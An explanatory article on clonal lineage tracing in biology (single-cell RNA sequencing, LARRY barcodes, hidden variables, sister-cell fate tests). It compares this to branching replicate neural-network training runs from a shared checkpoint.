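# Clonal lineage tracing in cells and replicate training runs branched from shared checkpoints

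## Why a snapshot does not settle what a cell or a network will become

Biologists use clonal lineage tracing to find out what the descendants of a single cell become. They insert a random DNA sequence, called a barcode, into the cell's genome. The cell's descendants inherit the barcode and together form a clone. Machine-learning researchers run a comparable experiment on neural networks, called spawning. They save a network partway through its training, copy it, and train the copies separately to see whether they end up in the same place. Both experiments investigate when the outcome of a gradual process becomes settled and what settles it, which a single measurement does not show.

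The state of a cell or a network is a measurement of it at one moment, such as the cell's RNA counts or the network's error. The fate of a cell is the mature cell type that its descendants become. For example, an immature cell in the bone marrow resembles none of the mature blood cells, and its descendants may become red cells or any of several kinds of white cell. A snapshot gives the immature cell's state, but predicting its fate from that state is difficult.

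### Single-cell RNA sequencing

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA (mRNA) and then building protein from that copy. Nearly all the cells of an animal carry the same genes, so the mRNA in a cell is a good indication of what kind of cell it is and what it is doing. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the mRNA molecules from each gene in thousands of individual cells at a time.

Cole (2025), in *Establishing single cell RNA transcriptomics*, divides the work into three steps. Laboratory staff first break the tissue into a suspension of separate cells, using enzymes and gentle mechanical force. They then isolate the cells, often one to a droplet of water in oil, and collect the mRNA of each. *The single-cell revolution in transplantation* explains that at this point they burst the cell open and let its mRNA stick to short strands of DNA that carry two labels. One label identifies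 the cell, and the other identifies the individual molecule so that copies made later do not count twice. (Biologists call the first label a barcode too, but it exists only in the test tube and no descendant inherits it.) Finally, software matches the sequences to known genes and fills in a table with one row for each cell and one column for each gene. Each row is the measured state of one cell, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

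Bursting a cell to measure its mRNA kills it, so nobody can measure it again an hour later or see what its descendants become. Sampling the tissue on several days adds information but does not remove the difficulty, because each day's sample consists of different cells. *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference* (2021) formalizes this by treating cells measured at different times as statistically independent draws, from which paths must be reconstructed. Experiments in which biologists disturb chosen genes and compare the treated population with an untreated one have the same limitation. They too produce what *Simulation-free Structure Learning for Stochastic Population Dynamics* (2025) calls "unpaired population snapshots".

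*Decoding cell fate* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) still describes single-cell methods as typically destroying the cell. One exception is Live-seq, which dates from 2022. It draws a little RNA out of a living cell through a microscopic hollow probe, and researchers can sample the same cell again. *Micro and nanoscale probes for spatiotemporal cell analysis and manipulation* (Budds, Escarião and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated sampling as a main attraction of such probes and lists throughput among the unsolved engineering problems.

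### Stringing different cells into paths

Trajectory inference computes likely paths of development from the measured states of different cells, without following any one cell. It depends on cells in a tissue being at different stages of development at the same time. One sample of bone marrow contains very immature cells, nearly mature cells and many in between, so a single time point can cover a range of the process. *DELVE* states this assumption explicitly. *The Human Cell Atlas* compares the method to working out where a mountain's lifts and trails run from snapshots of enough skiers.

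A typical program builds a graph by linking each cell to the cells with the most similar RNA counts. The user chooses a starting cell, usually one with signs of immaturity. The program then measures each cell's distance from the start along the links and reports it as pseudotime, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the graph forks, the program reports a branch point. A cell at pseudotime 0.3 thus represents an earlier state of a cell at 0.7, although both were alive at the same moment and neither descends from the other.

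The survey *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis* describes other families of methods. Random-walk methods estimate a cell's chance of moving from each state to neighbouring states, then use these estimates to compute its chance of ending up as each mature type. Optimal-transport methods match cell populations from two different days with as little total change as possible. RNA velocity compares mRNA that the cell has not yet trimmed into its final form with finished mRNA from the same gene; a surplus of untrimmed mRNA suggests that the gene's activity is rising. This gives a direction of change over a short period, but it relies on assumptions such as a constant trimming rate for each gene. *Connecting past and present* (Chen, Liao and Peng, 2022) points out that real cells may violate these assumptions.

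Pseudotime assumes that similarity between cells can stand in for time, as *Developmental scRNAseq Trajectories in Gene- and Cell-State Space* puts it. Predicting fate requires the stronger assumption that a cell's measured properties fully encode the probabilities of its possible future states, as Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*. Under this assumption, two cells with the same RNA counts have the same probabilities of reaching each future state, whatever their histories. According to Weinreb and colleagues, every method of trajectory analysis and fate prediction in use at the time implicitly made this assumption.

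### Two populations with the same snapshot

Suppose a tissue contains immature cells with indistinguishable RNA counts, half of which will become type A and half type B. In one version of the tissue, every immature cell is undecided and has an equal chance of becoming either type when it matures. In another, each cell's fate is already set by how its DNA is packed (its chromatin state), which the RNA counts do not show. If all the immature cells divide, die and mature at the same rates, the two versions produce identical snapshots on every day of sampling. Trajectory inference therefore draws the same fork for both and gives every immature cell a 50% chance of each fate. That figure is correct for each undecided cell, but for cells whose fate is already set it is correct only as an average, because each cell's actual chance of becoming type A is either 0 or 100%.

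Chromatin state acts here as a hidden variable, a lasting property that influences the outcome but does not show in the measured state. Weinreb and colleagues list other candidates: chemical modifications of proteins, the location of proteins inside the cell, metabolism, and the cell's surroundings. They also caution that such a property may well alter the expression of at least one gene, in which case it is not hidden. Chromatin in particular interacts constantly with the genes that a cell is using. *Lineage tracing meets single-cell omics* (Wagner and Klein, 2020) adds that measurement noise or an analyst's choice of which genes to keep can obscure an informative gene. A failure to predict fate from RNA data is therefore weak evidence that the cell's RNA lacks the information.

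The example also shows why a fork on the map does not always mark a decision. Wagner and Klein call a fork a "false branch-point" if it appears only because cells with different, already restricted fates overlap in their early states.

Comparing two copies of each cell would distinguish the two populations. Let *p* be a cell's probability of becoming type A. If the copies' fates are independent, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In the undecided population, *p* is ½ for every cell, so half of all pairs differ. In the already decided population, *p* is either 0 or 1 for each cell, so no pair differs. The snapshot is compatible with both populations because it constrains only the average of *p*, which is ½ in each. Cells of one clone can serve as approximate copies, and barcodes can identify them.

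Hidden variables are one of four obstacles that Weinreb and colleagues derive from a simple piece of bookkeeping, the population balance equation:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot (c\,v) + R\,c$$

Here *c* is the density of cells at each point in the space of states, *v* is the average velocity of the cells at that point, and *R* is the net rate at which cells appear there (by division or arrival) or disappear (by death or departure). Under the equation, the number of cells in a small region changes by what flows in, minus what flows out, plus the net gain. A snapshot provides an estimate of *c* but not of *v* or *R*, and many combinations of those two fit the same *c*.

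Cells spread evenly along a line of states could be developing in either direction. If new cells enter at the left end and mature cells leave at the right, development runs rightwards. If the entrance and exit are swapped, it runs leftwards with the same density. If the states form a ring instead, the cells may circulate clockwise, circulate anticlockwise or jitter in place, again with the same density. In the equation, adding to *v* any circulating flow *u* that satisfies ∇·(*cu*) = 0 leaves *c* unchanged. Even the average velocity does not determine how individual cells move, since a slow drift to the right may come from all cells moving slowly together or from cells moving both ways, with a small majority going right.

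Every method resolves these ambiguities by making assumptions. Weinreb and colleagues state theirs explicitly in a method called population balance analysis. The user supplies estimates of the entry and exit rates and of the amount of randomness. The method assumes no hidden variables and no circulation, so cells drift downhill on a fixed landscape, with random jolts. More recent machine-learning methods also have trouble with circulation. *Beyond Gradient Flow* (2026) analyses two of them, flow matching and Schrödinger-bridge matching, which both construct motion that carries one snapshot into the next. Under idealized conditions that include exact optimal-transport pairing, flow matching returns a purely downhill flow, which has no circulation. Schrödinger-bridge matching adds only a downhill correction to the motion the user assumed at the outset, so it cannot produce circulation unless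 that motion already had some.

Inferred paths are still useful as hypotheses. Wagner and Klein recommend treating dynamics predicted from snapshots this way, and *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* likewise warns that an inferred trajectory does not establish which cells descended from which.

### What a training run consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a picture as input and outputs a probability for each possible label. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers over a set of examples, and training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

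At each step the training program computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here *w* is the list of weights, *t* the step number, *g* the gradient and *η* the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over all the examples at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random group of examples, called a minibatch. With 50,000 training images and minibatches of 128, one pass through the data takes 391 steps, and a run usually makes many passes.

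Chance enters a training run in several places. At initialization, before the first step, the program fills the weights with random numbers. It then shuffles the examples before each pass through the data, and this data order determines which images share a minibatch and when the network trains on them. Many programs also apply augmentation, which alters the images at random, for instance by flipping or cropping them. All these choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but is determined entirely by one starting number, the seed. Hardware is another source of randomness. Graphics processors may add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and because they round as they go, the totals can differ in the last digits. Training noise is the randomness that acts during training, from data order, augmentation and hardware. It does not include initialization,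 and researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network partway through training. For a run to continue exactly, the checkpoint must hold the weights, any running averages that the update rule keeps, the position in the learning-rate schedule, and the current position of the random number generator. If the hardware is also set to compute in a fixed order, a researcher can stop the run, resume it later and obtain exactly the same final network. Resuming with a new seed instead produces a run that shares the original's history up to the checkpoint and then diverges. A researcher can branch a hundred such runs from one checkpoint, then do the same from an earlier one. Biologists cannot rewind a cell, and sister cells, meaning cells of the same clone, are only approximate copies.

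A snapshot does not settle what a network will become either, though the problem takes a different form. A researcher can read every weight in a checkpoint, whereas RNA sequencing does not measure a cell's chromatin state. But researchers usually track the loss or the accuracy, a single number that summarizes perhaps millions of weights, and a great many settings of the weights can produce the same number. Two checkpoints with the same loss may therefore develop into quite different finished networks. Even the full list of weights does not help much by itself, because there is no general formula for predicting from it where further training will lead. The straightforward way to find out is to continue training from the checkpoint more than once.

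### Three questions to keep apart

An outcome is already settled if it would be the same however the remaining chance events fell. For a cell with two possible fates, this means that the probability *p* of a given fate is close to 0 or 1. A network trained with a fixed seed on fully repeatable hardware is predetermined from its first step, so researchers instead test whether a checkpoint leads to the same outcome under different training noise. The answer also depends on the conditions, since a cell bound for one fate in its normal surroundings may take another if a biologist moves it.

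*Does the measured state reveal the outcome?* The answer depends on the measurement as much as on the cell or the network. In the population whose fate was already settled, the RNA counts did not reveal that fate. RNA counts might also correctly show that a cell has a 70% chance of becoming type A before its fate is settled. A better instrument can change the answer without changing when the cell's fate is settled.

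Two networks can have very different weights and compute exactly the same function. For example, exchanging two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, moves many weights but leaves every output unchanged. Conversely, two networks with the same test score may make mistakes on different examples, or behave differently on inputs unlike any in the test. Separate cell lineages can also converge. Chen and colleagues cite the definitive endoderm, the embryonic layer that gives rise to the lining of the gut, whose cells come partly from the embryo proper and partly from tissue outside it. Further evidence would be needed to show that these different histories make the cells work differently.

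## How DNA barcodes link a cell's state to the fate of its relatives

RNA sequencing kills the cell it measures, so biologists who want to know both a cell's state and its fate have to measure the state in one sister cell and the fate in others. *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation* (Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called LARRY (lineage and RNA recovery). The team applied it to immature mouse blood cells, which develop into many types within days, and found early fate biases that RNA counts had missed.

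### From one infected cell to a matched clone

The LARRY barcode consists of 28 random DNA letters inside a gene for green fluorescent protein. Addgene, a repository that ships DNA constructs to laboratories, describes the layout in its *Camargo Lab LARRY Barcode Library Version 1* as seven blocks of four random letters, with a fixed pair of letters between neighbouring blocks. Software can use the fixed pairs to recognise a barcode among other sequences.

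A virus carries the gene into a cell and inserts it permanently into a chromosome, so the cell's descendants inherit it. The cell transcribes the gene, including the barcode, into mRNA, so single-cell RNA sequencing reads the barcode along with the cell's other mRNA. One measurement then shows both the cell's state and which clone it belongs to. Transcription also makes many copies of the barcode, as Wagner and Klein point out, whereas researchers must amplify a barcode that exists only in the genome before they can read it.

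After infecting the cells, Weinreb and colleagues let them grow for about two days, then divided the culture in half. Two days allowed about three divisions, which turn one cell into as many as eight. With eight cells in a clone, the chance that a random split puts at least one in each half is 127 in 128. If they had split the culture after the first division, each clone would have had only two cells, and the chance would have been 1 in 2.

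They sequenced one half immediately, then put the other half back into culture or transplanted it into mice and sequenced its descendants later. Wang and Klein reanalysed the culture data in a 2021 preprint, *Learning dynamics by computational integration of single cell genomic and lineage information*. The samples came from days 2, 4 and 6 after barcoding, during which the cells matured into ten identifiable types.

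Software then groups the cells by barcode. Suppose one barcode appears in three immature cells on day 2 and in twenty neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, on day 6. The three early cells show roughly what the neutrophils' ancestors looked like on day 2.

The culture experiment yielded 130,887 sequenced cells and 1,816 clones with members in both an early and a late sample, or one such clone for every 72 cells. The transplantation experiment yielded 182,173 cells and 817 such clones, or one for every 223 cells. Many sequenced cells contribute no link because they carry no readable barcode or none of their relatives were found at the other time.

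Wagner and Klein call this design clonal resampling. It requires that removing part of a clone does not much disturb the remaining cells, and that cells divide symmetrically, so that the members of a young clone start out in similar states. The method suits cultures and blood better than solid tissue. *Single‐Cell Mitochondrial Lineage Tracing Decodes Fate Decision and Spatial Clonal Architecture* describes an experiment with LARRY barcodes in human blood organoids, which are small three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells. The researchers found it hard to remove half of the cells and let the rest keep growing, so they barcoded two separate batches and harvested one on day 4 and the other on day 8. Only 4 of 7,361 barcodes occurred in both batches, and they discarded those, so no clone in the experiment links an early state to a late fate.

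Where these links exist, they can suggest genes to test. Wagner and Klein describe an experiment by Biddy and colleagues, who used a similar method called CellTagging while converting fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) into precursors of endoderm. About 30% of the cells converted over 28 days. The successful clones already had a distinct RNA profile at an earlier time, and adding one of the predictive genes, *Mettl7a1*, to the procedure made conversion more efficient. This intervention is better evidence that the gene influences the outcome than the correlation across clones.

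### How often unrelated cells share a barcode

A barcode identifies a clone only if no other infected cell received the same one. Barcodes are rarely too short to provide enough different sequences. As Kebschull and Zador explain in *Cellular barcoding* (2018), a sequence of *N* random letters has 4^*N* possible versions, about a million for 10 letters and about 10^18 for 30. The 28 letters of LARRY allow about 7 × 10^16, but a laboratory can make and store only a tiny fraction of these, and the LARRY library held about 500,000.

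Suppose that *n* = 5,000 cells each draw one barcode at random from *B* = 500,000 equally common ones. A given cell avoids a match with any one other cell with probability 1 − 1/*B*. Its chance of sharing a barcode with at least one of the 4,999 others is therefore

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^{n-1} \approx \frac{n-1}{B} = \frac{4{,}999}{500{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

So about 50 of the 5,000 cells share a barcode, nearly all of them in pairs. An experiment of this size is practically certain to contain some false clones, but 99% of the cells have a unique barcode. Addgene distributes a library with 245,979 listed barcodes, about half as many, and with that library about 2% of the cells would share a barcode. According to *Advancements in prospective single-cell lineage barcoding and their applications in research*, the first barcoding studies used only about 100 different sequences.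 With 100 barcodes, even in a group of just 20 labelled cells, each cell would have a 17% chance of sharing its barcode with another.

In a real library, a match is more likely than this calculation suggests if some barcodes are more common than others. If a tenth of the 500,000 barcodes made up half of the library, the average chance of a match would rise from 1% to about 2.7%.

Barcode sharing makes cells look less committed to one fate than they are. If one ancestor produces only neutrophils and an unrelated one produces only monocytes (another kind of white cell), a shared barcode merges them into a single clone that appears to have made both. The size of this error depends on the analysis. Wang and Klein's program CoSpar uses clones to infer transitions between cell states. In their simulations, it lost accuracy detectably only when each barcode mixed more than ten clones on average.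 A simpler method that averages over all the early and late cells of a clone lost much more accuracy.

A cell may also carry two barcodes because two viruses infected its ancestor. This is harmless, since the descendants inherit both barcodes and the pair is rarer than either one alone. CellTagging relies on such combinations. Its 8-letter barcodes have only 65,536 possible versions, but about two billion possible pairs. Two barcodes also appear together when two cells end up in the same droplet during sequencing, and software has to find and remove these cases.

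### How well sister cells stand in for one another

Sequencing destroys the early cells in a LARRY experiment, so researchers infer what those cells would have become from the fate of their sisters. This assumes that the sisters were still alike when the researchers split the clone. Weinreb and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing the RNA counts of sister cells, and found a median correlation of 0.846. In 70% of cases the sisters fell into the same cluster of similar cells or the nearest neighbouring cluster, and about 10% had diverged.

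The correlation is hard to judge by itself because even unrelated immature blood cells use many of the same genes, so they are correlated too. The cluster result is easier to interpret. It suggests that an early sister's state is usually fairly similar to that of the cells left in the culture, but not always. When they differ, a prediction of fate from the sister's RNA can fail even though the RNA of the cells left in the culture would have been enough. Sisters with similar RNA counts may also differ in properties that RNA sequencing does not measure, such as chromatin state.

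The longer researchers wait between barcoding and the first sample, the more time sister cells have to drift apart. Wang and Klein call this spread clonal dispersion. In one of their simulations, cells developed towards one of two fates, and the first sample came five divisions after barcoding. By then every clone had spread so widely over the range of states that the raw clonal data no longer showed any early bias towards either fate. Sampling sooner would reduce the spread, but each clone would have fewer cells to split between the two samples.

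When cells are barcoded also limits what their clones can reveal. Wagner and Klein point out that barcodes carry information about relationships only from the period when the marked cells are dividing. A cell that stops dividing before it receives a barcode forms a clone of one, so its barcode cannot link it to any relatives.

### Missing cells and unequal growth

Sequencing detects only some of a clone's cells, which can make the clone look more committed to one fate than it was. If half of a clone's late cells are neutrophils and half are monocytes, and sequencing detects three of them, the chance that all three are the same type is 2 × (½)³, so a quarter of such clones would appear to have a single fate. With five cells, the fraction falls to one in sixteen. Barcodes can also go undetected, for instance because a cell has shut down the inserted gene. Wagner and Klein wrote in 2020 that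 nobody knew the precise detection rates of existing methods, and they asked researchers to measure the rate in each study.

Growth after the fate decision also distorts estimates of a cell's tendency towards each fate. Suppose one of two sister cells becomes a monocyte and divides once, while the other becomes a neutrophil and divides three times. The late sample would then contain two monocytes and eight neutrophils. Cell counts would suggest an 80% tendency towards neutrophils, although only one of the two sisters became a neutrophil. Wang and Klein accept this distortion by defining a transition as the fraction of a cell's progeny found in a later state, which combines the effects of division, death and differentiation.

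Unequal growth also affects which clones researchers can use at all. A clone links early to late only if sequencing catches at least one of its late cells, and a clone with more late cells has more chances. Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger (2024), in *Cellular proliferation biases clonal lineage tracing and trajectory inference*, worked out the size of this effect. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the fractions of cells sampled early and late, *b* the probability of reading a sampled cell's barcode, and *G* the number of the clone's cells alive at the late time. The chance of missing one late cell is 1 − *r*₂*b*, and the chance of missing all of them is roughly that number to the power *G*. An early cell therefore enters the linked data with probability

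$$P = r_1 b\left[1 - (1 - r_2 b)^{G}\right]$$

In their example, each type A cell leaves one late cell and each type B cell leaves two. Both samples take 50% of the cells, and every barcode is readable. If there are 200 early cells of each type, the early sample contains 100 of each. Of these, 50 type A cells have a late relative in the second sample, as do 75 type B cells, because the chance of missing both late relatives of a type B cell is only one in four. The linked data are 40% type A and 60% type B, although the early population was half and half.

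This example assumes that cells survive early sequencing, but in LARRY only the sisters of a sequenced cell can leave descendants. The bias remains after accounting for this. Suppose every clone has four cells left in the culture after the early sample, each A cell again leaves one late cell and each B cell leaves two, and sequencing catches 10% of the late cells. Then 34% of the A clones (1 − 0.9⁴) and 57% of the B clones (1 − 0.9⁸) turn up again, so the linked clones are 38% A and 62% B. Sequencing all the late cells would remove the bias, and sequencing very few would push the ratio of A to B clones towards 1 to 2, the ratio of late cells.

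The argument holds even if A and B look the same. Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger note that it applies to any grouping of cells that correlates with growth rate. If A and B had identical RNA counts but were already committed to different fates, the estimated chance of fate A from the linked clones in the last example would be 38%, when the true chance was 50%.

They found a discrepancy of the expected kind in real data, from barcoded blood cells sampled on days 5 and 10 of a T-cell experiment. Immature cells made up about 90% of the day-5 cells in linked clones, compared with 50–70% in the whole sample and in the other groupings they checked. Either faster growth of the immature cells or a higher death rate among the descendants of the other cells would explain this, and the data include no growth or death rates to distinguish the two. In simulations, unequal growth lowered the average correlation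 between CoSpar's predicted fates and the true ones by about 0.1 once the combined rate of sampling and barcode detection had fallen to around 40%. The error bars overlapped, so this is weak evidence that unequal growth harms predictions, though the bias in the proportions follows from the mathematics.

Clones seen at a single time do not have this particular bias, and Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger suggest using them to correct for it in clones linked across time points. For now, clonal data are a noisy standard for judging other methods. Wang and Klein used the LARRY clones to compute cells' bias towards becoming monocytes or neutrophils. Cross-validation gave a correlation of only 0.72, which they treat as the upper limit for any prediction of that bias.

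### Barcodes that accumulate edits

LARRY barcodes are static. They stay the same after insertion, so all the descendants of an infected cell look equally related, whether they separated at the first division or the tenth. Other methods keep changing the barcode as the cells divide. Many use CRISPR–Cas9, in which the enzyme Cas9 cuts DNA at sites that match a short guide RNA. Researchers build target sites into the genome and supply Cas9 and the guides. When the cell repairs a cut, it often drops or adds a few DNA letters, and its descendants inherit the change.

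Suppose one cell acquires edit *a*, and later one of its daughters acquires edit *b* and the other acquires edit *c*, both at other sites. At the end of the experiment, some cells carry *a* and *b*, and others carry *a* and *c*. Edit *a* marks them all as relatives, while *b* and *c* mark two branches of the family. With enough edits, software can reconstruct a tree of cell divisions. As Zhou and colleagues note, researchers can identify clones directly from a static barcode, but with an edited barcode they must infer a tree, which can be wrong.

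Wagner and Klein compare about a dozen barcoding methods. One, TracerSeq, inserts new static barcodes into a zebrafish embryo over successive cell divisions. Another, PolyLox, uses the enzyme Cre to shuffle a stretch of DNA into one of more than 1.8 million arrangements.

| Method | How the barcode arises | Length (DNA letters) | When cells receive it | Do unrelated cells often share one? | Readable from mRNA? |
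|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARRY | A virus inserts it | 28 | Once | No | Yes |
| CellTagging | A virus inserts it | 8 | In several rounds | No | Yes |
| TracerSeq | An enzyme inserts it | 20 | Continuously | No | Yes |
| PolyLox | Cre rearranges it | 2,152 | Continuously | Yes | No |
| scGESTALT | Cas9 edits it | 363 | Continuously | Yes | Yes |

Unrelated cells often share Cas9 edits because some repair errors are much more common than others. Researchers can reduce the problem by using replicate experiments to identify the common edits, then ignoring them. Other faults are harder to correct afterwards. Two cuts close together can remove everything between them, including earlier edits. Cas9 may also use up all the target sites early, so the barcode can't record later divisions. Wagner and Klein also cite experiments in which Cas9 activity killed human stem cells and others in which it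 delayed the development of mouse embryos. *Assessing the inference of single-cell phylogenies and population dynamics* describes a newer class of recorders alongside those that collect edits at random.

Experiments in mice have shown that edited barcodes can record how cells are related inside an intact embryo, where researchers could not remove half of the cells and let the rest keep developing. But researchers usually read the barcodes and the RNA together at the end, so the lineage tree shows which mature cells share an ancestor but not what that ancestor's RNA counts were. To test whether an early state reveals a later fate, researchers have to measure part of the clone while its cells are still immature.

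## Sister-cell tests for fate bias that RNA measurements miss

If an immature cell's RNA counts contain all the information relevant to its fate, no other information about the cell should predict its fate better. Weinreb and colleagues compared how well a cell's fate was predicted by its RNA and by the fate of its sisters. They split barcoded clones and let the sisters mature in separate wells or, after transplantation, in separate mice.

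In culture, sisters in separate wells reached the same fate in 70% of clones, compared with 22% expected by chance. Their discordance, the share of sister pairs that reach different outcomes, was therefore 30%. The sisters could not influence each other after the split, so something they shared before it must have influenced both. RNA measurements might have captured that shared factor, because sisters also start out with similar RNA counts. Weinreb and colleagues therefore ran two further tests of whether the RNA could explain the agreement.

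### Predicting fate from a mature sister

Let *S* be the early state of a clone, as its RNA counts show it on day 2. Let *L* be the late state of a sister that matured in one well, and *F* the fate of a sister in another well. Suppose there is no hidden variable. *S* then determines the probability of every later outcome, and chance acts independently in the two wells:

$$L \leftarrow S \rightarrow F$$

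This is a Markov chain with *S* in the middle, which means that anyone who already knows *S* learns nothing more about *F* from *L*. (The same condition holds if the chain is written as *L* → *S* → *F*, the usual form in textbooks.)

The data processing inequality applies to any such chain. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

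For the separated sisters, the inequality is

$$I(L;F) \le I(S;F)$$

So the late sister can't carry more information about the other sister's fate than the early state does.

Weinreb and colleagues measured how often predictions were right, not mutual information, but the same limit holds for accuracy. Someone who sees that the late sister is in state *l* does best to guess the most probable fate, which is right with probability max *P*(*f* | *l*). Because *L* is connected to *F* only through *S*, *P*(*f* | *l*) is an average of *P*(*f* | *s*) over the early states *s* that could have led to *l*. The largest value of an average cannot exceed the average of the largest values:

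$$\max_f P(f \mid l) \;\le\; \sum_s P(s \mid l)\,\max_f P(f \mid s)$$

Averaging over all late states *l* turns the left side into the best accuracy possible from the late sister and the right side into the best accuracy possible from the early state.

A sister cell's fate can improve on predictions from RNA when clones differ in a way that RNA measurements miss. Suppose all the cells in a culture have the same RNA counts, but half of the clones have a 90% chance of becoming type A and the other half a 30% chance. From RNA alone, the best guess is always A, which is right 60% of the time. If one sister has matured into A, its clone probably belongs to the 90% group, and the other sister becomes A with probability 75%. If the first sister became B, the other becomes B with probability 62.5%. Guessing that a cell will share its sister's fate is therefore right 70% of the time overall. Knowing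 each clone's true probability would raise this to 80%, because a sister's fate also depends on chance and so only partly reveals that probability.

The measured accuracies exceed the limit. In culture, predictions from the mature sister were correct in 76% of 502 clones, and predictions from the early RNA in 60%. After transplantation, the accuracies were 70% and 52%, from 69 clones. If each clone counts as an independent trial, the standard error of each culture accuracy is about 2 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the 16-point gap. For transplantation, each standard error is about 6 points, and the 18-point gap is only a little over twice its standard error. These errors are rough because the two accuracies come from the same clones.

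The wells' shared culture medium does not explain the result, because it pushes all clones in the same direction and so does not make a cell resemble its sister more than it resembles unrelated cells.

The classifier is a more serious concern. The inequality compares the best possible predictions, but the 60% comes from a classifier that had to learn which genes matter from a limited number of clones. Predicting from a mature sister takes hardly any learning, since the best guess is usually that the cell will share its sister's fate. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what the classifier failed to learn from the RNA.

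### Counting mixed clones

Weinreb and colleagues' other test counts mixed clones, in which the sisters take different fates. If a cell becomes type A with probability *p* and otherwise type B, two independent sisters differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Now take many clones with the same RNA counts. The RNA can reveal their average probability, written *p̄*, but a hidden variable may make *p* higher in some clones and lower in others. The average of *p*² equals *p̄*² plus the variance of *p*, so the expected share of mixed clones is

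$$\mathbb{E}[2p(1-p)] = 2\bar p - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p^2] = 2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

A hidden bias therefore lowers the share of mixed clones by twice the variance of *p*. (The formula holds for any pair of independent copies, including training runs branched from one checkpoint.)

If every cell has *p* = 0.6, the expected share of mixed clones is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. If half of the clones have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the expected share is 18% in the first half and 42% in the second, or 30% overall. The 18-point difference is twice the variance of *p*, which is 0.09. A biologist who knew only the RNA measurements would predict 48% in both cases.

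In 408 clones, Weinreb and colleagues found fewer mixed clones than the RNA predicted, which is what a hidden bias would produce. Such a shortfall shows how widely *p* varies, but not whether any cell has fully committed. In the example, 30% of clones are mixed and no cell has committed to a fate. The same percentage would be mixed if 22.5% of the clones were certain to become A, 15% were certain to become B, and the remaining 62.5% had a 60% chance of A.

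The formula also assumes that sisters adopt their fates independently. Sisters that stay close together may receive the same signals and end up alike, which lowers the count of mixed clones even if they inherited no bias. Other divisions reliably produce two unlike daughters. If every division produced one A cell and one B cell, 100% of pairs would be mixed, while 2*p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds 50%. A tendency towards opposite fates could therefore mask a hidden bias.

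### Noisy RNA counts as an alternative explanation

Weinreb and colleagues acknowledge that noisy RNA counts could produce the same pattern in both tests. Suppose a single gene determines fate. Cells bound for type A contain ten of its mRNA molecules, cells bound for type B contain none, and the two groups are equally large. If sequencing catches each molecule with a probability of 5%, it misses all ten in 60% of the A cells (0.95¹⁰), which then look the same as B cells. The best rule is to guess A if the gene is detected and B if it is not, which is right for only 70% of cells. A mature sister predicts fate perfectly, so it is a better predictor than the early RNA data even though the cell's RNA completely determined its fate.

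The mixed-clone test goes wrong in the same way. Of the cells in which the gene is not detected, 37.5% are bound for A. The formula predicts that 47% of their clones will be mixed, but none are. The theory behind both tests requires the RNA that the cell actually contained, but sequencing samples only part of it.

Pooling RNA from several early sisters would help to distinguish noise from a variable that RNA doesn't reflect. With three early sisters from each clone, the chance that sequencing misses the gene in all three falls to 22%, and accuracy rises to 89%. If nothing in the RNA reflected the cell's fate, accuracy would stay at 50% however many sisters biologists pooled. However, clones with several early cells are less common, and they probably grow faster than average.

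Another possible objection is that the sisters had already diverged when Weinreb and colleagues separated them. *Differentiation is accompanied by a progressive loss in transcriptional memory* reports experiments that measured RNA in related cells after one or two divisions. Sister cells resembled each other more than unrelated cells of the same type did, but differentiating sisters differed more than self-renewing sisters. The gap was wider among cousins, one generation later. A sister sampled early may therefore be a poor stand-in for the other just when cells begin to specialize.

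Drift alone can't explain why a mature sister predicts fate better than early RNA. If sisters were assigned at random to the early sample and the wells, the sequenced cell was on average no worse a stand-in for the cell whose fate is being predicted than the founder of the mature sister's population was. Drift weakens both predictions, and the mature sister has had four more days of chance events since the split. So with noise-free measurements, equal numbers of sisters in each sample and no hidden variable, the mature sister could not predict fate better than early RNA. This argument doesn't apply to the mixed-clone test. If the sequenced sister has drifted, its RNA is a less accurate measure of the state the other sisters shared, which has the same effect as measurement noise.

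*Mapping Transcriptomic Vector Fields of Single Cells* reanalyses mouse T cells, a kind of white blood cell, that an earlier team had captured together with their sisters and cousins, and finds no sign of a hidden variable. Among pairs of cells with similar RNA counts, related cells were no more alike in RNA velocity (the estimated direction in which a cell's gene activity is changing) than unrelated cells, so kinship added nothing to what the RNA already showed. This is a weaker test of fate than Weinreb and colleagues' experiment, because RNA velocity describes change over a short period, while the blood cells in that experiment had days in which an initial bias could take effect.

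### What chromatin adds to RNA

If a property outside the RNA influences fate, measuring it should improve predictions. A property that one instrument misses may be detectable with another. *Maps of variability in cell lineage trees* describes families of T cells over up to five generations, with fate defined as the average size of the fifth-generation cells. Most of the variation in fate depended on which cell had founded the family, but the founder's own phenotype did not predict it. Founders of large cells were not, on average, large themselves. RNA counts might have revealed differences between founders that these measurements missed.

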